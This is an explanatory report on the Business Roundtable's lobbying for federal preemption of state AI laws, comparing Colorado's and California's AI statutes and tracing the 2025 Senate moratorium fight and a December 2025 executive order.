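# The Business Roundtable's lobbying for federal preemption of state AI laws

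## What is the Business Roundtable, and which state AI laws does it object to?

The Business Roundtable is an association of more than 200 chief executives of large American companies. It lobbies the federal government on economic policy. In autumn 2025, it asked the White House to support overriding state laws written specifically for artificial intelligence. Several states had passed such laws by then, but Congress had passed no general AI law.

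The Business Roundtable was founded in 1972. Its *About Us* page lists past chairs, beginning with W.B. Murphy of Campbell Soup and including the heads of Alcoa, DuPont and General Motors. The Roundtable claims there that its members lead companies that "support" one in four American jobs and almost a quarter of US gross domestic product. "Support" can include work at suppliers as well as direct employment. The Roundtable repeated the figures in its 2025 filing on AI rules without showing how it calculated them.

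Writing on AI policy usually distinguishes developers, which build AI models or systems, from deployers, which use them in their business, for example to screen job applicants. The Business Roundtable says its members include some of the world's largest developers and users of AI, along with companies that are only starting to use it. An older copy of its member list, *Members*, includes the manufacturer 3M, the water-heater maker A. O. Smith and the medical company Abbott. The Business Roundtable's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations* lists Adena Friedman, who runs the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, as chair of the technology committee. That range of industries suggests that deployers far outnumber developers among the members. A state law about training the most powerful models would therefore directly affect only a handful of members, while one about software that ranks job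 applicants could affect almost any company large enough to belong.

### Preemption, ceilings and floors

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can displace a great deal of state law or very little, and much of the argument over AI is about how much it should displace.

Suppose Congress gives AI developers 30 days to report a serious accident, and one state already requires a report within 15. If the federal rule is a ceiling, states cannot be stricter than Congress, so developers have 30 days everywhere. If it is a floor, states can be stricter but not more lenient. Developers then have 15 days in that state and 30 in states with no rule of their own, and the federal deadline would override a state's 45-day deadline.

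A developer can obey both deadlines under the floor by sending every report within 15 days. But a company that wants one procedure for the whole country will end up following the strictest state's rules. This is a large part of businesses' complaint about a "patchwork", preemption supporters' word for many differing state laws on one subject.

The choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor was still open in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described a different lobby, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, arguing for a single national rulebook while Congress weighed a floor. The Roundtable's 2025 filing used neither term. It asked for "broad federal preemption" that would avoid a patchwork of state laws. A floor leaves stricter state laws in place, so the natural reading is that the Roundtable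 wanted a ceiling.

### The laws the Roundtable has named

The Business Roundtable's filing, *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, is undated but almost certainly from October 2025. It includes a count of state bills as of that month, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) had invited comments until October 27.

In it the Roundtable objected to "AI-specific state laws and regulations" as a category and said little about any one of them. It argued that the costs of these laws fall on Americans well beyond the states that have them, and named California, Colorado and New York as examples of such states. A footnote cites two California statutes as examples: SB 53, on the most capable AI models, and AB 2013, on the data that developers use to train generative AI. It cites no statute from Colorado or New York. New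 York's best-known AI law, the RAISE Act on frontier models, was still awaiting the governor's signature at the time.

No Roundtable text found so far discusses Colorado's AI Act in detail. The filing mentions Colorado only by name, in a parenthesis. The Business Roundtable's *Statement on Trump Administration's National AI Legislative Framework* welcomes a federal law that avoids "a patchwork of state rules" and names no state. The Roundtable also did not sign the letter on the Colorado bill that the American Financial Services Association and 15 other groups sent to the state's governor (AFSA, 2024). Other business lobbies have attacked the Colorado law clause by clause, but the Roundtable's view of particular clauses can only be inferred from its general complaints about overlapping requirements and compliance costs.

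### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado's Act deserves the closest look because it covered ordinary business uses of AI, where most Roundtable members would encounter it. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a comparison of the Act with its later replacement by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, calls the Act the first comprehensive AI law in any state.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, which it defined as those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people, including decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. A bank's AI model for scoring loan applicants would have been high-risk even if a loan officer made the final decision, provided the score was a substantial factor in it. The definition excluded spell-checkers, spreadsheets, and chatbots whose terms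 of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content.

The Act applied to developers and deployers doing business in Colorado. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, noted in a brief that the Act had no size threshold for coverage, unlike state privacy laws. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from some of the duties, however. A company that bought an AI system and substantially altered it could become a developer if the change created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination.

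Both groups owed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or effects that result from the use of an AI system. Developers also had to give deployers documentation about their systems. Deployers carried the heavier load:

- They had to run a risk-management program and assess the impact of each high-risk system every year.
- They had to tell people when a high-risk system was helping to decide something consequential about them.
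- After an unfavorable decision they owed the person an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and a way to appeal.

*Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, from the software industry association SIIA, reports that legislators removed a section on general-purpose AI models to narrow the bill. Only the state attorney general could enforce the Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), many companies feared that private litigants would try to exploit ambiguities in the text even though the Act gave them no right to sue.

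### Delay and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 with open reluctance. A month later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a public letter to revise it. By August, Axios reported in *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight*, legislators in other states were treating the law as a model while Polis was planning an overhaul. Rodriguez defended the law, telling Axios that "the first one through the glass ceiling is the hardest."

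The revision took two years. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025), who would have enforced the Act, told legislators that it had moved through the statehouse too quickly and carried a significant risk of unintended consequences. Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session later that year, they only delayed the Act's start from February to June 30, 2026.

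xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act, and on April 27, 2026 a federal court blocked its enforcement while the case went on. Within three weeks the legislature had replaced the law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7, the House passed it 57 to 6 two days later, and Polis signed it on May 14. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concludes that the 2024 Act will not take effect.

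The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the phrase "high-risk" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. To count, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants. The duty of reasonable care is gone, and so are the annual impact assessments and the risk-management programs. These duties remain:

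- Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, what its known limits are and how a human should review its output.
- Deployers must notify people before using such a system on them. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must describe in plain language what part the system played.
- A person who loses out may correct inaccurate personal data and ask for review by a human with authority to overturn the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable."

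The attorney general still enforces the law. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. The state need not offer this period to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. In discrimination suits under existing law, courts must assign the developer and the deployer each their share of the fault. The statute also lets lenders rely on notices they already send under federal credit law if those notices cover the same matters, and it exempts many uses by insurers and health-care companies that other rules govern. Those provisions partly address the complaint about duplicated obligations, which the Roundtable has made in general terms.

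### Where Colorado's law stands in December 2026

Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect. SB 26-189 is law, but its duties begin on January 1, 2027 and apply to decisions made from that day on. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the same date and lists a second AI law, on chatbot safety, that takes effect that day.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, but they were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a separate and much larger business federation, that companies get at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final.

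The other is the court case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the April order as a temporary restraining order against the old Act. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in June that the block on enforcement also covers the new law. LawFuel says xAI is to request an injunction within 28 days of the state finishing its rules, and the block lasts until 14 days after the court decides that request. If that is right, the new duties will apply to companies from January 1, but the attorney general may be unable to enforce them for some time afterward.

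### The same hiring tool in two states

California's regulations on automated decisions, adopted under its consumer privacy law, also start to apply on January 1, 2027. The Roundtable did not cite them, and it is debatable whether a rule made under a privacy statute is an "AI-specific" law. Still, they offer an example of what "patchwork" can mean. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found that the two states' rules differ quite a lot in what they cover.

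Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants. A recruiter who understands the scores reads them alongside the applications and has the authority to ignore them. In California, the regulations do not apply because the software has not "substantially replaced" human decision-making. In Colorado, the recruiter's role probably would not matter. If the score contributed to a rejection, the software materially influenced the outcome, and the employer must give the applicant notice, an explanation and a chance at human review. California also exempts businesses below certain thresholds, including revenue of roughly $28 million a year, while Colorado does not. A national employer can give every applicant the strongest protections any state requires, but it still has to work out what each state requires.

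### California's laws on AI models

The two statutes in the Roundtable's footnote concern the companies that build AI. Their background is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to yearly outside audits, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. The Roundtable's filing doesn't mention SB 1047, which never became law and so can't be preempted.

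SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, also covers frontier models but relies mainly on disclosure. It took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have trained a model above the same computing threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

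The Business Roundtable seems to object to SB 53 more because it is a state law than because of what it requires. In the same filing, the Roundtable urged the federal government to encourage "safety and security frameworks" and disclosure of test results for frontier models, which is close to what California requires. But it also said that rules should apply to all companies regardless of size or revenue, which conflicts with the design of SB 53.

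AB 2013 covers many more developers and has no revenue threshold. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Since January 1, 2026, these developers have had to post a summary of their training data on their websites, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed it. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model also counts as a developer, so a Roundtable member that considers itself only a user of AI could come under the law by retraining a purchased model and offering the result to the public.

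## What has the Business Roundtable asked Washington to do?

When the Business Roundtable first made proposals on AI policy, in 2022, it did not ask Congress to override state AI laws. By March 2025 it wanted "strong preemption", and that autumn "broad federal preemption". It has been less consistent about whether Congress needs to pass a general AI law at the same time.

### From voluntary principles to preemption

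In January 2022 the Roundtable published ten AI principles for companies and ten recommendations for government. Kahn (2022) reported in *CEOs of America's biggest companies detail how to achieve 'responsible A.I.'* that 61 chief executives from 18 industries helped write them. The Roundtable recommended that regulators write rules for particular uses of AI, check for gaps in existing law before adding to it, and focus enforcement on bad actors. None of the recommendations concerned state AI laws, which were rare at the time.

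Julie Sweet, the head of the consulting firm Accenture, led the committee behind the documents. In 2022 she told Kahn that a single AI law covering all industries would not work well because the United States already had so many competing federal and state rules for each one. By 2025 the Roundtable was instead citing overlapping rules as its reason for wanting federal AI legislation.

In July 2023, the Business Roundtable (2023) sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) a letter summarizing its AI principles. It said companies should guard against unfair bias where an AI system can have serious consequences for people, explain how the system reaches its outputs where they can, and give deployers enough information to use it responsibly. Colorado's 2024 Act made versions of all three legal duties. The Roundtable wanted companies to choose their own methods, and it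 wanted the government to issue guidance on managing bias before imposing any requirements. The only state laws it asked the federal government to preempt were privacy laws. The Business Roundtable (2023) had also written to the Commerce Department about AI accountability that June, and the Business Roundtable (2024) later answered questions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about President Biden's AI order.

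The Business Roundtable later released a set of white papers, while Adena Friedman of Nasdaq chaired its technology committee. The release is undated but probably comes from 2024, because the Roundtable used it to call for funding for the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in late 2023 and renamed in mid-2025. The Roundtable wanted policymakers to define "high-risk" with industry and other interested groups, and to avoid labeling whole categories of AI use as risky. Colorado's 2024 Act defined high-risk systems broadly, which is roughly what the Roundtable advised against. The Roundtable does not mention state law in its summary of the papers.

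In March 2025, the Business Roundtable asked for preemption in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a national strategy then in preparation. It urged the administration to work with Congress on a national framework, and wrote that federal legislation with "strong preemption" should protect consumers and give businesses certainty. It said states were acting because the federal government had not. By its count, legislators in 47 states had already introduced more than 700 AI-related bills that year, as many as in all of 2024.

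By October the Business Roundtable put the count at more than 1,100 bills in 50 states, "nearly double" the 2024 figure. Its two filings are inconsistent on the size of the increase. If 2024 had about 700 bills, 1,100 is an increase of a little under 60 percent. The counts also include introduced bills, most of which never become law.

In its October filing, the Roundtable now wrote that its approach "does not require comprehensive legislation" and that the government could adopt targeted guardrails through a mix of laws, regulations and executive actions. It still said it supported protecting consumers, but no longer tied that protection to preemption in the same sentence. OSTP had asked about regulations rather than new legislation, which may partly explain the change. Preemption would still need Congress at some point, because a president cannot displace state law without authority from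 a statute or the Constitution.

The scope of the request is also unclear. In different parts of the same filing, the Roundtable asked the government to preempt "state laws related to AI", "certain state regulations" that complicate AI development and use, and "AI-specific state laws". California's privacy rules on automated decisions are clearly related to AI but may not be AI-specific.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for AI, and the Business Roundtable welcomed it the same day. Kristen Silverberg, its president, said that a federal AI law that avoids a patchwork would give businesses certainty, and she offered to help with bipartisan legislation. In her three-sentence statement, she did not use the word "preemption" or say what the law should require of companies. With the statement, the Roundtable returned to asking for an act of Congress, as it had a year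 earlier.

The Business Roundtable has been quieter about presidential action against state AI laws. Through August 2026, no title on its list of public statements refers to President Trump's December 2025 order on the subject. In December 2025, the Roundtable did welcome a Trump order on proxy advisers, which advise shareholders how to vote.

### What the autumn 2025 filing proposed

The October filing is the fullest account of what the Roundtable wants. In it, the group argued that overlapping state requirements raise compliance costs and leave companies unsure what they may do. It also argued that one state's law can affect customers across the country, because companies want to offer the same product to all their American users. The filing gave no estimate of the costs and no example of a product that a company had delayed or withdrawn.

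The Roundtable also argued that a lack of rules can hold back AI, because companies spend time and money working out whether they are breaking laws not written for AI. It therefore wanted federal regulators to issue guidance on how existing rules apply to AI. By this reasoning, a federal law that only removed state AI laws would solve only part of the problem.

The Roundtable made some allowance for industries that states regulate, and named insurance. It wrote that a federal approach should "consider" existing state rules for particular sectors and the need for guidance in such industries. It did not say whether that would mean leaving a state insurance commissioner's rules on AI in place or only giving insurers separate federal guidance.

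Several of its other proposals concern federal rules, including one for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests an AI product under supervision while an agency waives or modifies a rule. Companies would apply for the waivers, and each agency would decide whether to waive or modify its own rules by judging whether those rules fit the administration's aim of advancing American AI. Agencies would use what they learned to improve the rules, and would plan how companies move from the sandbox to full compliance. A federal agency normally cannot waive a state law, so a company in a federal sandbox could still be breaking one, which gives the Roundtable another reason to want preemption.

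The Roundtable preferred voluntary standards for managing risk. It praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that helps organizations identify, measure and manage the risks of AI systems. It had also praised the framework in 2023, so this part of its position has changed little.

The Roundtable did want binding rules against some AI-generated deception, such as knowingly using a false likeness of someone's face or voice to deceive the public. In Business Roundtable's *Enhancing Trust in Digital Spaces*, Friedman had urged Congress to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. This is probably the kind of law the Roundtable means by a "targeted guardrail", since it prohibits one harmful use rather than regulating AI in general.

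The Business Roundtable also listed federal rules it wanted agencies to loosen. It asked the Federal Reserve to declare that its guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to test and oversee the models they rely on, does not apply to generative AI or AI agents. This request is in tension with the Roundtable's argument that heavily regulated sectors such as banking need few new AI rules because existing ones already work, since the guidance is one of those existing rules. The Roundtable could reply that the guidance was a poor fit for generative AI, but then banks would need something in its place.

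The Business Roundtable also made requests that had little to do with state AI laws, including faster permits for data centers, more open government data, and clearer intellectual property rules for training AI. It has published a separate energy agenda for AI.

### The eight criteria

The Roundtable ended its general recommendations with eight criteria for AI regulation and asked OSTP to revise or remove any rule that did not meet them. The Roundtable has not published an assessment of any state law against these criteria. The last column below applies them to California's SB 53 and to SB 26-189, the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act in May 2026.

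| Criterion | What the Roundtable wants | How the state laws compare |
|---|---|---|
| Context-specific | Rules for defined uses of AI, not for models or algorithms | Colorado regulates uses. SB 53 regulates models. |
| Risk-based | Rules for demonstrated risks in high-risk uses | Colorado covers a set list of important decisions. SB 53 addresses rare catastrophes, which a company could call speculative. |
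| Adaptive | Required outcomes in place of detailed procedures | Colorado prescribes notices and deadlines. SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks. |
| Clear | A distinct role for each company in the supply chain | Colorado gives developers and deployers separate duties. SB 53 covers developers only. |
| Proportional | Enforcement that focuses on bad actors | Colorado generally allows 60 days to fix a violation, but need not allow it for knowing or repeated ones. |
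| Universal | The same rules for companies of every size | Colorado has no revenue threshold. SB 53 has one for its most extensive duties. |
| Coherent | No duplication of an industry's existing rules | Colorado lets lenders rely on some federal notices and exempts many insurance and health-care uses. |
| Consistent | Standard rules within and between sectors | Each state can standardize rules only inside its own borders. |

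Colorado's new law does fairly well here, and better than SB 53. But however well each state writes its law, a national company may still face different rules from state to state. If that is the Roundtable's main concern, improving individual state laws will not satisfy the group.

### Supporting disclosure while objecting to SB 53

SB 53 is the law the Roundtable can least consistently ask Washington to preempt, because it resembles the Roundtable's own recommendations. The Roundtable called for "targeted transparency and accountability requirements" for frontier models, including safety frameworks, test results and model cards. Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how it performed.

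Someone could hold both positions if they care mainly about which government makes the rule. They may think SB 53 is reasonable but that a law like it should be federal. If California, New York and Illinois each require a safety framework with different contents and deadlines, a developer has to check its framework against three laws, even if it agrees with the purpose of all of them. One federal requirement would avoid that.

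The Roundtable may also want something weaker than SB 53. It asked the government to "encourage" the requirements and pointed out that many developers already publish model cards. SB 53 enforces its requirements with civil penalties, and it also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. A company could support publishing a safety framework voluntarily but oppose a law that lets a state sue over it. It is unclear from the filing whether the Roundtable wants a federal replacement to make compliance mandatory.

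The Roundtable's objection to exemptions based on company size is easier to reconcile with rules that cover only frontier models. A law can define those models by the computing power used to train them and apply to every company that trains one, whatever its revenue. Such a law would be stricter than SB 53 for a small developer with a very large model.

The Roundtable defended this position by arguing that exemptions create a "regulatory cliff" for growing firms and that a rule that needs them is probably too burdensome for everyone. Its members are large companies, so an exemption for small ones does nothing for them and may help their competitors, an interest the Roundtable did not mention. It was more flexible in its privacy proposals, where it suggested considering whether a law should cover small companies that handle little personal data.

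Model cards and safety frameworks for frontier models still conflict with the first of the Roundtable's eight criteria, that rules should address uses of AI and not models. A model card describes a model, and a safety framework applies before anyone knows all the model's uses. The Roundtable may see frontier models as an exception, because it described them as harder to understand than other AI, but it did not present them as one.

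### The model of the privacy campaign

The Business Roundtable's request on AI closely resembles one it was already making about personal data. In its *Framework for Consumer Privacy Legislation*, it asked Congress for a national law that would preempt any state or local rule on how organizations collect, use or share such data. It requested this ceiling preemption much more plainly there than in any of its AI documents.

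The privacy framework is also more specific about what people would get in return. Consumers could see and correct the data a company holds about them, ask the company to delete it, and make choices about its sale. States could no longer write their own privacy rules. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the national law, and state attorneys general could sue in federal court on behalf of their residents, but individuals could not sue. A company would count as obeying the law if it followed a federally approved industry code and had an independent check of its compliance.

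Neither of the Roundtable's 2025 filings on AI specifies who would enforce federal AI rules, whether state attorneys general would have a role, or whether someone wrongly rejected for a job by an AI system could go to court. The privacy framework is detailed enough for a legislator to weigh the loss of state laws against the federal protections offered in exchange, but the AI filings are not.

In March 2025 the Business Roundtable compared state AI laws to the patchwork of state privacy laws that companies had already experienced, which it said hindered innovation and made it harder to serve consumers. It presumably wanted Congress to act before the same thing happened with AI. The privacy campaign suggests that passing a federal law can take a long time. In April 2026 business groups including the Roundtable were still welcoming the introduction of a privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act. According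 to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (2026), the groups said the bill would create a single national standard and build on protections that states had developed.

### Developers and deployers want different things

Companies that build AI and companies that use it can both dislike a patchwork of state laws and still disagree about the federal law that should replace it. Colorado's new law, for example, requires companies that use AI to send notices and explain adverse decisions, which costs them money, but it also entitles them to information about the system from its developer. If Congress preempted the whole law without a replacement, a bank that buys AI software would be free of those duties but would lose its legal right to the information. A large bank could probably get much of it by contract, but a small one might not.

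Firms that build AI into their own products, including Salesforce, Docusign and Atlassian, have also formed a lobby, according to Axios' *AI Integrators Council launches* (2025). The lobby's director complained that policy proposals often took too simple a view of the industry.

In November 2026, seven big companies that deploy AI formed their own group, America's AI Deployer Council (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*). The seven were FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They complained that AI policy discussions had left out the companies that use AI. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that AI developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses have to manage the consequences. He also worried that a developer might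 suddenly shut down a faulty model that other companies had built into critical systems.

Neither complaint is about state law, and a rule that addressed the first would add to developers' duties. Mills does not mention the Roundtable or any council position on preemption, so there is no basis for treating the council as part of the Roundtable's campaign. The two do have ties through people. The Roundtable named Mary Barra of General Motors as its next chair in September 2021, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan is also a former chair. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) reported in August that Dimon was trying to unite large companies around a common approach to AI risk. JPMorgan joined the council three months later, but it is unclear whether the council grew out of that effort.

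The Roundtable's members include both AI developers and deployers, which may help explain why its AI documents are vague where the two groups' interests conflict. Its "clear" criterion calls for distinct roles along the supply chain but doesn't specify which company should be liable for which harm. A developer and a deployer could both accept that wording while expecting the other to bear more of the liability. They can more easily agree on preemption in principle.

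### How it lobbies

Besides submitting public filings, the Roundtable employs its own lobbyists and hires outside firms. Legis1, a legislative data service, reports that the Roundtable hired Sightline Advocacy in March to work on AI and cybersecurity. The article is undated, but it cites bills from the summer of 2025 and Sightline's client registrations for that year, so the hiring was most likely in March 2025, the same month the Roundtable asked the administration for "strong preemption". Tyler Stephens, who leads the Sightline team, spent six years on the Senate Intelligence Committee staff. His background suits work on cybersecurity at least as well as work on state AI laws, and Legis1 does not report what the team has told Congress about preemption.

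The Roundtable has also used Fierce Government Relations, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and the law firm Akin Gump. Legis1 does not link these firms to AI and gives no spending figures for them. The Roundtable has long lobbied on tax, trade, financial regulation and immigration too. Federal disclosure reports list the issues an organization lobbied on but give only one spending total for all of them, so the Roundtable's total does not show how much it spent on AI or on preemption.

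Those reports do not list some of its influence separately. In June 2026 the Business Roundtable welcomed an executive order on AI and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Its chief executive, Joshua Bolten, thanked the administration for engaging with businesses while drafting the order. He did not mention state laws in his statement.

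## What happened to the 2025 moratorium, and what has Congress done since?

In May 2025, two months after the Business Roundtable asked for "strong preemption", the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws, and the leading House bill dealt only with rules for developers of the most powerful models.

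### The House text

The House included the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which it passed mostly along party lines on May 22, 2025. According to the law firm McDermott's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, the moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. It would have covered existing laws, such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The bill contained no federal AI rules to replace the state laws.

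It made exceptions for four kinds of state law:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy or operate
- laws that put no "substantive" requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or it applied equally to other systems doing similar work
- reasonable fees and bonds that treated AI like comparable systems
- criminal laws

The second exception was the hardest to interpret, because the bill did not define "substantive". A state law on every method of scoring loan applicants would probably have survived, while one on AI scoring alone would not. McDermott noted that this could encourage states to write laws covering far more technology than AI.

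Alvarez (2025) criticized the moratorium's definitions in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. She argued that they could apply to virtually any computational tool, and that courts would struggle to separate laws that "regulate" AI from laws that "facilitate" it. Private parties could also have sued to enforce the moratorium, so states might have spent years in court over its meaning.

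### How the Senate rewrote it

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions that have no more than an incidental effect on the budget, and the Senate's nonpartisan parliamentarian advises on which provisions it excludes. A ban on enforcing state laws involves no federal spending or revenue, so the House text was likely to fail that test.

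Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to solve this by tying the ban to BEAD, the $42.5 billion federal program that funds state broadband grants. Alvarez found that the first Senate version mentioned BEAD only in passing. It would have bound every state, including those that took no new money, and it dropped the exception for criminal laws. After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more closely to the funding. The Center for American Progress still read the revised text as a general ban, and thought it put states' existing BEAD grants at risk as well as the $500 million the bill would add.

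Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee described the provision very differently. Its *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* called the $500 million an optional program for states. It also announced that the parliamentarian had "once again" found that the provision complied with the Byrd Rule, and Cruz declared the issue settled.

The two readings matter because they put very different sums at risk. Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a state such as California could easily have turned down to keep its AI laws. Only a threat to the much larger BEAD grants would have put real pressure on such a state. But that threat would also have made the provision work more like a general ban, which was harder to defend as a budget measure.

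Cruz also tried to narrow the ban. On June 25 he released a version that still let states pass "tech-neutral" laws that affect AI, such as general consumer protection laws. The committee said this protected state laws on child sexual abuse material, but it may not have protected all of them. Utah, for example, had recently extended its legal definition of such material to AI-generated images, and a law that names AI may not count as tech-neutral.

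Cruz's last attempt was a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had vowed to strip the moratorium from the bill. They agreed on an amendment that cut the moratorium to five years. Blackburn then turned against the amendment, arguing that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections for privacy and for children online. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium and passed the rest of the bill.

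### Why it lost so heavily

Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) named Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that made the moratorium a priority. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick campaigned for it online, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called it the "correct small government position".

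The moratorium's supporters had few votes to spare, however. Democrats were united against the whole bill, and if all 47 members of their caucus voted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four of the 53 Republicans to join them. At least four Republicans told Bloomberg in June that they had reservations. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri firmly opposed it, and Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to remain free to innovate. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long", so the five-year version might have won him over. When Blackburn abandoned the five-year version, Cruz lost his best chance of a majority.

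That explains a narrow defeat better than a vote of 99 to 1. Most of the provision's remaining supporters probably saw that it would lose and did not want to be on record defending it. Alvarez also concluded that the vote did not mean almost every senator opposed a ban on state AI laws. She blamed drafting flaws and the effort to fit the provision into reconciliation. Her view carries some weight because she opposes preemption and could have presented the vote as a rejection of the whole idea.

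### The Roundtable's part

The Business Roundtable issued seven statements supporting the budget bill or its tax provisions between May 12 and July 1, 2025. None of their titles mentions AI. In one, on June 17, the group welcomed the Senate Finance Committee's tax bill, which was separate from the Commerce Committee's AI provision.

On June 28, when the bill still contained the moratorium, the Business Roundtable urged the Senate to pass the bill quickly. The only reason its president, Kristen Silverberg, gave was that the bill would protect and improve on the benefits of Trump's 2017 tax reform. Three days later the Senate removed the moratorium and passed the bill, and the Roundtable applauded the same day. Its support clearly did not depend on the moratorium, though it might well have applauded the bill with the moratorium included.

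Other business groups explicitly supported the ten-year moratorium. In a June 9 letter to Senate leaders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) "strongly" supported it, arguing that it would give Congress time to consider national rules. Five other national associations and more than a hundred state and local business groups signed the letter, but the Roundtable did not. The Senate Commerce Committee also quoted supporters including the Chamber, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation, but not the Roundtable.

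The committee quoted only some of the supporting organizations and linked to a longer list. The Roundtable could be on that list, or could have backed the moratorium in a letter or a private meeting. Its lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2025 might show whether its lobbyists worked on the provision, but groups do not have to state in these reports which side they took. Bloomberg Government found that companies had mostly left the lobbying to trade associations, such as the Chamber and the tech group INCOMPAS.

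The Roundtable does not explicitly endorse the moratorium in any of these documents, and its general support for preemption is weak evidence that it backed this measure. In March 2025 it had asked for a federal law that would both override state laws and protect consumers. The moratorium would have overridden state laws without adding federal consumer protections.

### The defense bill

Cruz promised to bring the moratorium back. In September 2025 he published a legislative framework for AI and proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies seek relief from federal rules that held them back. On November 17, Punchbowl News reported that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The next day, Trump publicly argued that state overregulation threatened AI investment.

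The defense bill was attractive because Congress passes one every year. But outside reconciliation, the provision would have needed 60 Senate votes, including at least seven from the Democratic caucus. The attempt failed, and Trump turned to an executive order.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. He argued that AI companies needed "a central source of approval" and could not go to California, New York and other states separately, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported. The order did not itself cancel any state law. It gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

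- The attorney general had to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. It also had to set conditions that would deny states with such laws their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after they pay for broadband construction.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

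Only the Justice Department acted on time, creating its task force on January 9, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. In June, the Commerce Department had still not published its list or its funding conditions.

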